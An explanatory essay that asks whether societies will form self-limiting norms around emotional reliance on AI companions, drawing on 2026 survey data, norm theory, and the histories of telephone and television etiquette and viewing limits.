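# Will societies develop self-limiting norms around emotional reliance on AI companions?

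## AI companions, emotional reliance and two predictions

An AI companion is an artificial intelligence system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build products solely for this purpose. Replika, on the market since 2017, lets users choose an avatar, name it and decide whether it should act as a friend or a romantic partner. Character.AI lets users invent characters and talk to them. The term also covers general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT when people use them for company or comfort. All of these run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce fluent replies.

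Many people confide in AI companions, and two predictions about what comes next are common. One is that reliance will only grow, because each step makes the next one easier and turning back harder. The other is that families, workplaces, friends and governments will eventually settle on limits, much as many people believe they did with the telephone, the television and the smartphone. Deciding between the two requires defining "reliance", "norm" and "limit", since each word can mean several things.

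Companions are harder to count when they are defined by use instead of by product label, but *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason to define them that way. The researchers surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika, all of whom had spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot for at least a month, and interviewed thirty such users at length. People's use of the chatbots only loosely matched the marketing. Some confided in ChatGPT about their emotions, and some used Replika for help with writing. Earlier research cited in the paper found that around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion, and around a tenth of Replika users used theirs for practical problems.

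A sample of heavy users cannot show how common any of this is. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release in 2022, and a fifth of even that early number is 20 million people. A count that excluded them would miss a large part of the phenomenon, perhaps most of it. Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying on a podcast that young people especially use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach".

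Emotional reliance means regularly turning to an AI for comfort, closeness or help with feelings, so that one would feel its absence. It comes in degrees and is not in itself an illness or an addiction. People rely on siblings, pets and diaries in the same way. Turning to a chatbot on a single bad evening does not count. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a borderline case, a 15-year-old in Texas who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. This is emotional use of a general assistant, but whether it is reliance depends on whether he keeps returning with new worries and would miss ChatGPT if it were gone, which survey questions seldom cover.

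### How many people use AI this way

The widest-ranging figures for 2026 come from an online survey that Gallup, the polling company, ran with Boston Children's Hospital between 28 May and 21 August. It covered people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) gives the sample as more than 16,000, while *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026) gives the exact count as 15,925. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

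The 33% is the share of people who had used AI in that way. It does not show how often they did so or how much it mattered to them. The 68% is even less specific, since people may seek advice on practical matters as well as emotional ones. Gallup also asked the companion users to rate the relationship. Nearly half of those in Australia rated its quality as high, compared with only 12% of those in Poland. Gault reports that in most countries the most common rating was a middling one. About 93% of the whole sample had a close friend whom they saw in person, so at least three in four of the companion users must have had one too.

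A second international survey got nearly the same result. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found that more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries said they had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). "Having" a companion sounds like a stronger claim than having used AI as one. Most of those who said they had one also said they found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

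The figure for American schoolchildren is much higher. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17, and NPR reports that nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them either as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. This counts a pupil who asks for help calming down before an exam as well as one who talks to a chatbot every night. Another figure often cited alongside this one covers any use at all, including homework. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports, from a representative survey of 1,211 young people, that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion.

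Adults report far less, at least when the question is narrow. The Pew Research Center found that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% use them for company (cited in O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI as a secret confidant*). Among those aged 18 to 29, one in five use them for emotional support or advice, according to The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people’s relationships* (2026). Only 49% of adults use chatbots, so Pew's 10% is about a fifth of users, which agrees rather well with the earlier research on ChatGPT.

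*Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (Elon University, 2026) finds that 27% of American adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with language models. This broad category includes people who confide in a chatbot, ask it about important decisions, rehearse a romantic conversation with it, or would be unhappy to lose it. About a third of the group, or 9% of internet users, consider the bot a friend, which is close to Pew's figure.

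Emotional reliance itself is the hardest thing to find in these surveys. The Bennett School article reports a survey of 750 people in Britain, in which nearly one in 20 said they relied on AI for emotional support and one in 50 had chosen time with an AI companion over time with a real person. In a YouGov poll described by The Next Web, 13% of American adults had told a chatbot a secret or a problem that they had told no human being. Telling a chatbot once was enough to count, so the question measures a kind of trust rather than a habit. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports a more direct question, which asked young people to name the one platform they could not live without. Only 4% chose ChatGPT, while 66% of those under 13 and 32% of teenagers chose YouTube. This must understate the attachment somewhat, since each child could give only one answer and may miss ChatGPT badly while missing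 YouTube more. Even so, the result is hard to square with claims that a generation cannot do without its chatbots.

About a third of young people and something like a tenth of adults have used AI for company or comfort. The number who rely on it is probably much smaller, but nobody knows it well. General use is rising fast. Pew's figure rose from 33% to 49% in two years (TechSpot, *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society*, 2026), and *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. These two established pollsters differ by 16 points on how many Americans use these systems at all, which is a reason not to rely on any single percentage. More chatbot users will presumably mean more people who confide in chatbots, but the two predictions disagree about whether the typical user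 will come to rely on them more heavily.

### The ratchet and the correction

A ratchet is a process in which each step of adoption makes the next step easier and going back harder. *Even If AI Can Cure Loneliness — Should It?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the bluntest statement of the view that AI companions work this way. It grants that businesses selling a copy of human connection serve a deep need, but warns that they may be changing social norms "in ways that can't be reversed".

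*Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, largely explains why such reliance might be irreversible. Friends have limits and will say so when someone leans on them too hard. These rebuffs teach people what listening demands of others and how to tolerate being misunderstood. A chatbot has no such limits and asks for nothing back. Someone who gets used to it may lose patience with awkward silences and stop taking the risk of confiding in people who could hurt them. The more someone relies on a chatbot, the harder other people become to bear, which deepens the reliance. Rachel Wood, a cyberpsychology researcher cited by The Next Web, similarly says that patience, empathy and compromise atrophy when people substitute AI for real conversation.

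This is a claim about path dependence, the way earlier choices change which later choices are attractive or possible. A man who has taken his troubles to a chatbot for two years may want to call a friend and find that he has lost touch with his friends. The loop is plausible, but so far it is an argument about what would happen if certain skills decayed with disuse. Cheong and colleagues drew it from a discussion among thirteen researchers at a 2025 workshop, without measuring anyone's friendships, and they write that human ties "may" become harder to sustain.

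Ratchets can also come from other people's choices. In a collective trap, people use a product because others do, though many would prefer that nobody used it. For example, a teenager who dislikes a social network stays on it because her friends are there. AI companions do not fit this pattern well, because a chatbot listens just as well when nobody else has one. They would begin to fit it if human company grew scarcer as more people turned to chatbots. Antipov reports that researchers have not yet found convincing evidence that friendship with AI destroys human ties.

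Some people who are alarmed by AI companions still think emotional reliance on them can be curbed. In *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari describe systems so alluring that a user's consent to the relationship may be illusory. Yet they ask for new research and perhaps new kinds of regulation, which would have little point if reliance could not be curbed.

The corrective view is older than AI companions. In his 2010 essay *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, the programmer and investor Paul Graham wrote that societies eventually develop antibodies to addictive new things. His example was cigarette smoking, which became ordinary and then lost acceptance as customs turned against it. In *Indistractable* (2019), Nir Eyal, who writes about habit-forming products, applied the idea of "social antibodies" to the ways friends and colleagues discourage one another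 from looking at their phones. On this view, a period of excess is to be expected, because people have to see the harm something does before they can learn how to behave with it. Heavy use in 2026 is therefore no evidence that heavy use will last.

Graham was less optimistic than this suggests. He thought the turn against cigarettes had taken about a hundred years, and worried that technology now produces new temptations faster than customs can form against them. One of the best-known sources of the corrective view therefore also contains a fair part of the opposing case.

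Cheong and colleagues asked their thirteen researchers whether emotional reliance on AI was fundamentally different from earlier dependencies on technology, and slightly more said no than yes. That gives some reason to look to older cases for guidance, but no particular reason to expect restraint, because the older cases these researchers had in mind were social media and other products that companies designed to hold people's attention. Those who said yes pointed to how closely an AI adapts to the person using it; a chatbot, unlike a film star, replies to its users in terms that suit them.

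The main difficulty in testing both predictions is that each can be stretched to fit contrary evidence. Someone who expects correction can always say that the norms are still coming, and someone who expects a ratchet can say that any actual limit has only pushed the habit out of sight. Testing them requires knowing what would count as a norm, what sort of limit it sets, and whether people use the technology less once it is in place. Disapproval alone is not enough, because many people can disapprove of something without anyone behaving differently, and disapproval is already common. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans say chatbots hurt people who turn to them for social and mental health support than say they help.

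### What makes a rule a norm

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they think others follow it and expect them to do the same. This is a short form of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her account, a norm exists in a group when enough of its members know of a rule and prefer to follow it if they believe that most others follow it and that most others think they ought to as well. Compliance should weaken if people lose either belief.

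Suppose nobody in a family brings a phone to dinner. This is a norm if the daughter leaves hers in the hall because her parents and brother do, and because she knows they would give her a disapproving look if she did not. If her father starts answering messages at the table, she no longer believes that the others keep the rule and soon brings her own phone, though her opinion of phones at dinner has not changed. If she would leave her phone in the hall even when eating alone, she is following a personal habit or conviction rather than responding to her family's expectations.

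The relevant norm for AI companions is a self-limiting one, in which the people who use a technology restrain their own use and each other's. A law differs from such a norm because a state can impose it on people who see no need for it, though a law may help a norm develop by changing what people expect of each other. Thousands of people could each privately resolve to stop talking to a chatbot after midnight, but they would not share a norm if none of them knew about the others.

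### How a household takes in a machine

Domestication theory is the main attempt to describe how a new device becomes ordinary after someone buys it. The name comes from the taming of animals. As people fit a technology into daily life, both its use and their own routines change. Roger Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and David Morley set out the best-known version in 1992, in a study of how households take in communication technologies, and divided the process into four phases.

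When a family buys a smart speaker with a conversational assistant, appropriation is the step by which the speaker stops being merchandise and becomes theirs. The parents see it in a shop, argue about whether they want a microphone in the house, and bring it home. In objectification, they find a place for it. Putting it on the kitchen shelf rather than in a bedroom partly determines who will use it and who will overhear. In incorporation, the speaker becomes part of the family's routine. It runs the egg timer at breakfast and helps with spelling at five o'clock. The grandmother who lives with them gets into the habit of talking to it in the afternoons, when the house is empty, and has begun taking her tea in the kitchen to do so. Conversion happens outside the home. The family jokes to the neighbours about Grandma's new friend or avoids mentioning it, and either way tells other people something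 about what such a device is for and what sort of person talks to it.

The phases overlap in practice. Manufacturers also learn what households do and design the next model accordingly. Rules can arise at any point. The family's choice of the kitchen shelf is already a rule, though none of them would call it one.

The theory does not predict that use will fall. It describes how people fit a technology into their lives, and they may use one that fits perfectly all day. The four phases do not imply that the grandmother will talk to the speaker less next year. The communication scholar Nancy Baym describes a related sequence, in which a new medium seems first marvellous and strange, then capable of greatness and of horror, and finally so ordinary as to be invisible. Alarm dies down in the last stage, but use does not necessarily fall with it. Critics complain that domestication research relies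 on detailed case studies and yields few general lessons, and they are right about its value for forecasting.

Most AI companions run on a phone the household already has, so there is no new object for the family to argue over or find a place for. One person can start using a companion without the rest of the family knowing.

### Three kinds of limit, and five questions

A limit on purpose restricts what people may use a technology for. For example, a rule might forbid social calls on the telephone, or allow a chatbot to be used for homework but not for comfort after a breakup. A limit on place and time restricts where, when or in whose presence people may use the technology, as with "no phones at dinner". A limit on amount restricts total use, for example to an hour a day.

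Confusing limits on place, topic and amount makes the corrective view look stronger than it is. Only limits on amount target total use. A family that keeps phones away from the table may spend as many hours on them as before, in other rooms, and a person who stops discussing her marriage with ChatGPT may discuss everything else with it at greater length. Limits on place or topic can still reduce total use if the freed time goes to something else, but this has to be checked. They are also easier to enforce, because a family can see a phone at the table but not how many hours someone has spent on one that week.

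We can compare technologies as different as a hallway telephone and an AI companion by asking the same five questions about each: who bore the burden of its use, who could see that use, who could sanction it, what the supplier wanted, and how use changed afterwards.

People have most reason to object to someone else's habit when it harms them, as cigarette smoke can when it drifts across a room. With an AI companion, much of the harm, if there is any, falls on the user, who may not see it as harm. But some of it does reach others. The Next Web reported on a writer in Texas who discovered that her boyfriend had been complaining to ChatGPT about their relationship and had written that he was not proud of her. She said it felt like dating him and a robot.

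She had to discover it, which is why visibility needs a separate question. Bicchieri's conditions depend on what people believe about one another's behavior, and people are bad at judging what others do on private screens. They may wrongly assume that nobody else confides in a chatbot, or that everybody does.

Sanctions range from a friend's teasing to a fine or prosecution by the state. In between, a parent can take a phone away and an employer can write a policy. One of the most common sanctions is stigma, which is social disapproval of a person for what they do or are. But people may avoid it by hiding what they do, so stigma can make a habit harder to see without reducing it. An observer who went by appearances would then wrongly conclude that the stigma had worked.

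Suppliers matter because they may fight a limit, tolerate it or build it into the product. A company that earns more when people talk longer has an obvious reason to fight it. In the workshop that Cheong and colleagues describe, one researcher remarked that there is always a company behind the service, which can shut the chatbot down at any time. A television maker had no comparable power over a set after selling it. An AI supplier can also change a companion's manner overnight, for every user at once, to encourage more or less attachment.

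The question people most often skip is how use changed after a limit was introduced. Answering it requires measuring use before and after the limit, and the second measurement has to include anywhere use might have moved. If a family bans the chatbot from the kitchen and the daughter uses it in her bedroom for the same hour instead, the norm has not reduced her use.

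## The telephone: rules against social calls, 1880s to 1930s

Alexander Graham Bell introduced the telephone in March 1876, and by 1900 Americans had more than a million of them. At first, companies sold it mainly as business equipment. Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn’t the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* describes physicians and drugstores buying telephones to process orders, and business owners installing them at home to be reached quickly. Using the telephone for everyday conversation seemed laughable. One early critic warned against the "exchange of twaddle between foolish women", and businessmen forbade their wives to tie up the line.

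The companies discouraged chat too. Claude Fischer, a Berkeley sociologist who wrote *America Calling* (1992), a social history of the American telephone up to 1940, told WNYC Studios that the companies printed notices about proper use in their directories. The advice was to be "functional and quick and get off", and Fischer said this remained the message for about half a century. Most of the early managers had come from the telegraph business. Fischer's *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité* (1990) explains that these managers assumed people would use the telephone as they used the telegraph, and few people sent telegrams to gossip.

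Etiquette writers had a narrower objection. They accepted the telephone for some purposes but not for delicate ones, like inviting an acquaintance to dinner. In 1901 Annie Randall White called such invitations "never excusable, save among very intimate friends".

### How the rule failed

People chatted anyway. In the Saturday Evening Post's *What The Operators Overheard in 1907*, an operator describes an ordinary day. At nine, businessmen in a hurry bullied her until they got their number. At ten, women discussed clothes in great detail, sometimes for three-quarters of an hour. They had "flat-rate" telephones, so a long call cost them no more than a short one. The operator complained that her company set no five-minute limit and that she could not cut them off.

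In 1909 the manager of one telephone company surveyed how customers used the service and classed 30% of all calls as "idle gossip". These calls lasted seven and a half minutes on average. The manager chose the label himself and disliked such calls, so a more sympathetic observer might have reached a different percentage. If the other calls averaged three minutes, gossip took up slightly more than half of total calling time. Longer calls brought in no extra money on flat-rate lines.

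The women had good reasons to ignore the rule. Telephone historian Michèle Martin, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, says the telephone gave housebound wives far more company without the work of keeping up appearances for a visit. In an abstract reproduced by moazedi (2020), Fischer writes that the industry marketed the telephone first for business and then for housework, but women "appropriated" it for social ends.

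The rule against telephoned invitations gave way at about the same time. A 1906 *Los Angeles Herald* column, reprinted by Graber (2016), reported that hosts of the smartest informal dances constantly invited people by telephone. A piece on manners that Click Americana's *Good form* dates to 1911 treats social calls by telephone as correct. The same text, in Etiquipedia's *Etiquette and Invitations by Phone* (2025), adds that custom was rapidly removing the prejudice against telephoned invitations, even to formal gatherings, because a hostess who telephoned got her answer at once, while one who wrote might wait a week. Emily Post, who became the best-known American authority on manners, also accepted telephoned dinner invitations in *Etiquette in Society, in Business, in Politics and at Home* (1922), two decades after White's verdict, because custom had "taken away all opprobrium from the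 message".

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which headed the dominant Bell System, changed its mind about social calls later, in the 1920s. Fischer gives two reasons for the change. Cars were spreading much faster than telephones, and people bought cars largely for pleasure. Meanwhile, managers from marketing and journalism were replacing the old telegraph men. The new managers wondered whether they could sell the social calls that their predecessors had treated as a problem.

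One of the newcomers was Arthur Page, a former magazine editor who became an AT&T vice-president. In *Public Relations and Sales*, a speech to Bell's commercial managers, Page (1928) mocked the old rule against "frivolous conversation". He said it made about as much commercial sense as a car maker asking customers to drive only on serious errands. He also contrasted the car industry's advertising spending in 1927, about $120 million, with the telephone industry's, about $3.5 million.

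Most of Page's speech was about selling equipment and comfort. He wanted people to have a telephone beside the armchair instead of in the coat closet, and he described a friend who had thought his house fully equipped until the company's salesmen installed an intercom and about six telephones. AT&T had just switched $96,000 of advertising in women's magazines to "comfort and convenience". Page admitted that extra local business was not especially profitable. He and his colleagues had more hope of selling extra equipment and long-distance calls, and a sociable customer was clearly a better prospect for both than one who thought of the telephone as a solemn necessity.

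Some advertisements had promoted social calls earlier. A California company promised in 1911 that a farmer's wife with Bell service "cannot be lonesome", and a Bell advertisement of 1921 described a family's weekly call to exchange gossip. By 1931 a Bell sales manual was recommending regular calls to keep friendships intimate. People had been making social calls for decades before AT&T reversed its position, so the reversal cannot explain why they began. It ended the official discouragement of these calls and put money into promoting them. Fischer concludes that consumers alone made the telephone sociable, which is fair as an account of who started the habit but gives slightly too little credit to early advertising such as the 1911 example.

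Telephone managers and husbands made the rule against idle talk for other people, chiefly women, to follow, so it was never much of a self-limiting norm. Under Bicchieri's definition, people must also believe that others follow a norm, and anyone whose neighbour phoned to chat knew that others were breaking this one. Page thought the public had absorbed the idea that the telephone was "not to be trifled with", so the campaign may have shaped what people thought proper without much changing what they did. The rule about invitations was closer to a real norm because hostesses themselves held it, and it lapsed once enough of them found the telephone useful.

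### The manners that lasted

Other telephone rules survived. In *New Telecommunications Technologies And Emergent Norms*, the sociologist Gary Marx (1994) traces several of them to an inequality between the two parties. The caller knows whom they are calling and why, and chooses the moment, while the other person only hears a bell. People came to soften the intrusion with phrases that are still familiar, such as "is this a good time to talk?" and "I'll just take a few minutes." They also asked permission before calling someone at home.

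On a party line, several households shared one circuit. A long call kept the neighbours from using it, and any of them could pick up a receiver and listen, so good manners required short calls and no eavesdropping. People did not always comply. Marx recalls listening in as one of the delights of childhood in the 1940s, though it was a delight partly because the children knew they were not supposed to do it.

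Each of these rules protected somebody. Asking whether the moment was convenient protected the other person's time, keeping calls short left the line free for a neighbour, and not listening in respected the callers' privacy. The ban on gossip protected the company's capacity and the husband's business calls, but it required two people who were enjoying a conversation to stop for the sake of someone who was usually absent.

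Rosanna Schuyler's 1909 advice, in a column that Graber (2016) reprints, falls between the two. She allowed long conversations but asked people to hold them in the afternoon or evening, when they would not interfere with business, so her rule limited when people talked rather than why. She also thought it unwise to discuss personal affairs, because the operator, and sometimes others, could hear every word. That was a sound reason for caution, but much of it disappeared as direct dialling, which began to spread in the 1920s, removed the operator from many calls.

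Even the invitation rule also survived in part. The 1911 column that welcomed telephoned invitations still told readers not to answer a written invitation by telephone, partly because a maid might take the message and the hostess might never get it.

Telephone companies had more success teaching manners than discouraging gossip. Between 1916 and 1919 Bell ran newspaper advertisements telling customers to say who they were, stay calm when someone called them by mistake and say goodbye, according to *Early Telephone Etiquette*. *Disciplining Telephone Users*, a business history paper on the years 1880 to 1920, argues that such training largely worked, although many users flouted the rules. By the 1920s Americans answered promptly and followed the expected scripts. However, the habits that took hold were ones that made a call easier for both people on it.

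The evidence for these manners comes mainly from people who described or recommended them, so it tells us much more about what Americans thought was considerate than about how often they behaved that way.

### What the telephone did to visiting

In 1926 the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic fraternal society, asked whether the telephone broke up home life and the old practice of visiting friends. Fischer's *America Calling* is the most thorough attempt to answer this. Fischer studied how the industry advertised to households and analysed national figures on who subscribed. He also compiled social histories of three towns near San Francisco (Antioch, Palo Alto and San Rafael) and compared subscribers there by occupation, household and distance from the centre. He drew on interviews with 35 elderly residents as well.

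He found that the telephone did not replace visiting. Bicycle Research Project's *10* (2013), a reader's summary of the book, explains that people, especially women, used the telephone to organise events and coordinate with one another, so they arranged more events and saw each other more in person. It also strengthened existing ties within small local circles, though promoters had expected it to connect Americans with distant strangers.

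Small Home Gazette (2019) quotes what it describes as a 1930s survey, which concluded that most people thought telephoning had broken isolation and added to their social contacts. A minority, including some "family patriarchs" who thought their wives and children chatted too much, complained of gossip and unwanted calls. Mid-century studies mentioned by Smithsonian magazine found no sign that the telephone had reduced social contact. In some, people with telephones wrote more letters than people without them.

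This evidence doesn't prove that the telephone caused the extra company. Sociable people had more reason to get one, and they probably wrote more letters anyway. Cars were spreading in the same years and also made visiting easier. Elderly people's memories of events decades earlier are useful but selective, and Reed (2000), in *Book Review*, calls Fischer's sampling of some documents questionable. The evidence still counts against the fear that calls would replace visits. It also doesn't support the prediction, made between about 1890 and 1910, that the telephone would "abolish loneliness". Fischer (2021), in *Close and Far*, lists that forecast among the failures.

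### Five answers, and a friend who can hang up

Idle calls burdened the telephone company whose line they tied up, anyone waiting for that line, and sometimes the person who answered. Most of these people could tell when it was happening. The operator connected the call, neighbours could listen in, and anyone else in the room heard half of it. Mark Twain turned his wife's half of one conversation into a comic sketch in 1880. The failure of the rules against social calls therefore shows that a limit can fail even when the behaviour is easy to see.

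There were also ways to enforce the rules. Husbands could forbid calls, though many were presumably at work in the mornings. Marx notes that early companies cut off customers who used vulgar language, with some support from the courts. Some companies probably limited calls to five minutes, since the 1907 operator remarked that hers did not. But a company that disconnected a household for chatting would have lost a subscriber. Companies then went from wanting short calls to wanting as much use as customers would pay for.

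Nobody seems to have repeated the 1909 survey in a way that would show how use changed. Page reported that the number of telephones had grown by 29% in five years, against 6.5% for the population. When AT&T opened its transatlantic service in the late 1920s, the service's founders again expected most of the income to come from business callers. Time reported that 43% of the calls were social or frivolous, while only 25% were between bankers and brokers. *Technology's Retreat* (Fischer, 1987) traces a decline in rural telephony between 1920 and 1940, so people can give up a communication technology after adopting it. Farmers' economic hardship in those years is a likelier explanation for the decline than a revival of the rule against gossip.

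On its face, the telephone is a poor precedent for the corrective view, since the rule against social calls collapsed and social calling flourished. It is also a poor precedent for alarm, because those calls were conversations between people. Someone who telephoned a friend every evening was relying on a person who could be busy, get bored, ask for a favour in return or hang up. The friend's patience limited how much they called, even without a rule. A chatbot does not get tired of the conversation, and an extra hour with it is not spent with another person. The telephone's good effect on visiting therefore gives little reason to expect the same from AI companions.

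The lasting manners, which in Marx's view require an audience, are also hard to transfer to a conversation with only one person in it. Users don't need to ask ChatGPT whether this is a good time to talk, for example. But their conversations can still affect other people. The Texas writer whose boyfriend had complained about her to ChatGPT had a grievance about privacy, and a rule against telling a chatbot other people's secrets would protect people in her position, as the rule against listening in on a party line protected callers. It wouldn't limit how much time her boyfriend spent talking to ChatGPT about himself.

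## Television: household rules and hours watched

Americans took up television faster than any earlier home entertainment. Nearly two-thirds of households installed a set between 1948 and 1955, and by 1960 almost 90% had one, according to Lynn Spigel's *Make Room for TV* (1992). Alarm came at about the same time. In 1950 the *Ladies' Home Journal* ran a cartoon of a pale little girl with "telebugeye", a disease caused by watching too much. Over the next half-century parents made rules, paediatricians recommended a maximum number of hours, campaigners organised an annual week without television, and Congress required a blocking device in nearly all new sets. Television is therefore a long test of whether concern and rules are enough to reduce a habit.

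Many of the rules about television came from the households that used it, unlike the ban on telephone gossip, so they are better examples of self-limiting norms.

### Finding a place for the set

Spigel read every issue of four women's home magazines from 1948 to 1955. The magazines repeatedly discussed where to put the television. *Better Homes and Gardens* suggested the living room, the game room or some spot visible from three rooms at once. Others suggested hiding it. *American Home* proposed hinged panels covered with the spines of fake books, and *House Beautiful* showed a cocktail table from which the set rose at the push of a button. Rees found in *Consuming Television Lifestyle in 1950s and 60s Britain* that British magazines gave advice just as freely on buying, watching and displaying a set.

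Parents could limit viewing by choosing where to put the set. Van Brokhane, who produced educational radio for New York schools, put the family's set in a downstairs playroom so that it would not distract his teenage daughter from her homework. She could watch before dinner, but not afterwards on school nights. Another family let a boy watch his favourite morning programme once he had dressed and tidied his room. Television at mealtimes was a common grievance. In one 1950 cartoon, a mother sits at the dinner table while her children stare at the set in the next room, and she tells her husband to have the shop send a truck to collect it.

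As with telephone etiquette, the advice is a poor guide to what people did. A national survey in 1954 found that 85% of respondents kept the set in the living room, so few families could have followed the advice about separate viewing rooms. One Southern California family told researchers approvingly that they switched the set on at three in the afternoon, watched until ten and never went anywhere.

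*Television and Everyday Life* (Silverstone, 1994) helps explain why a family could fit a set neatly into its home and still watch it all evening. Silverstone, one of the researchers behind domestication theory, argued that television gave the room a focal point and, because programmes came on at regular hours, gave the household a timetable. He also compared television, which was comforting partly because it was always there, to the blanket or soft toy that helps a small child bear a mother's absence.

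### Rules about what, rules about how much

By the 2000s nearly all American parents said they had some rule about their children's use of media. *Distorting Numbers in the Debate over Parental Controls* (2007), a commentator's blog post, cites a survey of families with infants and preschoolers in which 85% of parents who let their children watch television had rules about what the children could watch. Of those parents, 63% said they always enforced the rules.

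In a Gallup survey of teenagers, however, 67% said their parents did not limit the number of hours they could watch. The two surveys covered children of different ages, and parents have a reason to describe themselves as stricter than they are. The surveys also asked about different things, since a parent can forbid violent programmes without limiting hours.

Rules of either kind seem to have been less widespread in earlier decades. In an early thesis on young children's viewing, Banks found that children chose the programmes in almost half of homes and that just over a quarter of families banned any programmes. In the 1980s the anthropologist Susan Kent studied Navajo, Spanish-American and Euro-American families and found few limits in any of the three groups, according to Scientific American's *How many TV sets do you have*.

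*No—You Can't Watch That* (Vandewater, Park and colleagues, 2005) studied the parents of children aged six and under. Parents who limited viewing time reported that their children watched less television, while those who limited programmes reported that their children watched more. Programme limits are unlikely to make children watch longer. The parents who set them also had a higher opinion of television and watched with their children more often, so their liking for it may explain the extra hours. The study does not prove that time limits reduce viewing either, since parents who dislike television may both set limits and own fewer sets. Still, a rule about content clearly does not show that a family watches little television.

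Nearly all these rules applied to children. The adults who made them were free to watch after bedtime.

### Two hours, one week and a chip

The American Academy of Pediatrics recommended that children watch at most two hours a day. Gallup compared this limit with Nielsen's audience measurements, which showed that children aged 2 to 11 were watching an average of three hours and 16 minutes, more than an hour over the limit. In 2016 the academy dropped the two-hour limit for school-age children and asked parents to set consistent limits of their own, with screen-free times and rooms. It kept a limit of one hour a day for children aged two to five.

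TV-Turnoff Week, which began in 1995, asked adults as well as children to stop watching. CYC-Net repeats the organisers' claim that 90% of participants who answered follow-up surveys had cut their viewing. But the surveys drew only hundreds of replies from millions of participants, and people who had gone back to their old habits had little reason to respond. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Families Tune Into Life During TV-Turnoff Week*, a mother said that her family had cut back permanently. The campaign may well have worked for families who wanted to watch less.

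Too few people took part in TV Turn-Off Week to affect the national figures much. Six million participated in 2001, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tubeless, for a Week*, or about 2% of Americans. In a survey of some 400 people reported by UPI (2004), 81% liked the idea of finding healthy alternatives to television, but only 25% thought it very likely that they would watch less that week. According to Vischer's *Turning Off TV Turn-Off Week*, the average household had its set on for 57 hours and 27 minutes during one such week in the mid-2000s, 1.7% below normal. That is about an hour less per household, the same drop as if one home in sixty had switched off completely. Vischer, writing on a personal blog, gives no source for the figure, and ordinary variation between weeks could account for a change that small.

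The V-chip let parents block programmes by their rating, using a password. Congress passed the law in 1996, and from January 2000 all new sets with screens of 13 inches or more had to contain the chip, though the Congressional Research Service notes that using it was optional. Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents and the V-Chip, 2001* (2001) found that 40% of parents owned a set with one. More than half of these parents did not know they had the chip, and only 17% of them, or 7% of all parents, had used it to block anything. Lack of awareness was only part of the problem, because 64% of parents who knew they had the chip had not used it. A Kaiser Family Foundation news release (2001) added that more than half of all parents had consulted the ratings themselves. Parents seem to have preferred to decide what to forbid and enforce it themselves.

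### How long people watched

Two main measures track viewing over the decades, and they can move in different directions. Nielsen's household figure counts the time when at least one person at home is watching, so a couple adds two hours by watching for an hour each at different times, but only one by watching together. Time-use diaries record what one person did the day before and count television only when it was the main activity.

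Daily household viewing rose for half a century. It averaged five hours and six minutes in 1962, according to the trade magazine Sponsor (1962), and peaked at eight hours and 55 minutes in 2009–10. The Atlantic's *When Did TV Watching Peak?* reports that viewing grew more in the 2000s than in any earlier decade on record. Nielsen's *Average TV Viewing for 2008-09 TV Season at All-Time High* attributed the rise to extra sets, more channels and digital recorders. The average home had 1.57 sets in 1975 and 2.86 in 2009, so some of the rise must reflect family members watching separately. But viewing per person also rose, by 20% in ten years, to four hours and 49 minutes a day in 2008–09, according to Nielsen.

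Total household viewing rose by more than three hours after 1962, although earlier figures could reasonably have suggested that the novelty had worn off and people were learning moderation. In "Videotown", a New Jersey town that an advertising agency surveyed every year, viewers became more selective from 1954, and individual viewing then levelled off, Broadcasting reported in 1957. Nationally, the share of homes watching in prime evening hours fell from 58.4% in 1958 to 54.9% in 1962, but daytime viewing grew enough to keep the household total steady.

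Viewing of "traditional" television has fallen steeply since about 2010, partly because of how the category is defined. Fortune's *Americans still glued to their TVs* (2012) pointed out that Nielsen's category left out Netflix streamed to a television set. Switching from a cable channel to Netflix therefore reduces "traditional" viewing but not the time a person spends watching. By November 2025, YouTube and Netflix together took up 22% of all time spent with television sets, according to The Desk (2025).

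Viewing time recorded in the diaries, which are less sensitive to how the picture reaches the screen, has hardly changed. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) gives an average of 2.6 hours a day for 2025, half of all leisure time. The average was also about 2.6 hours in the bureau's first survey, in 2003, and 2.8 in 2015. A government shutdown left a six-week gap in the 2025 diaries, but the missing weeks are very unlikely to have changed the average much.

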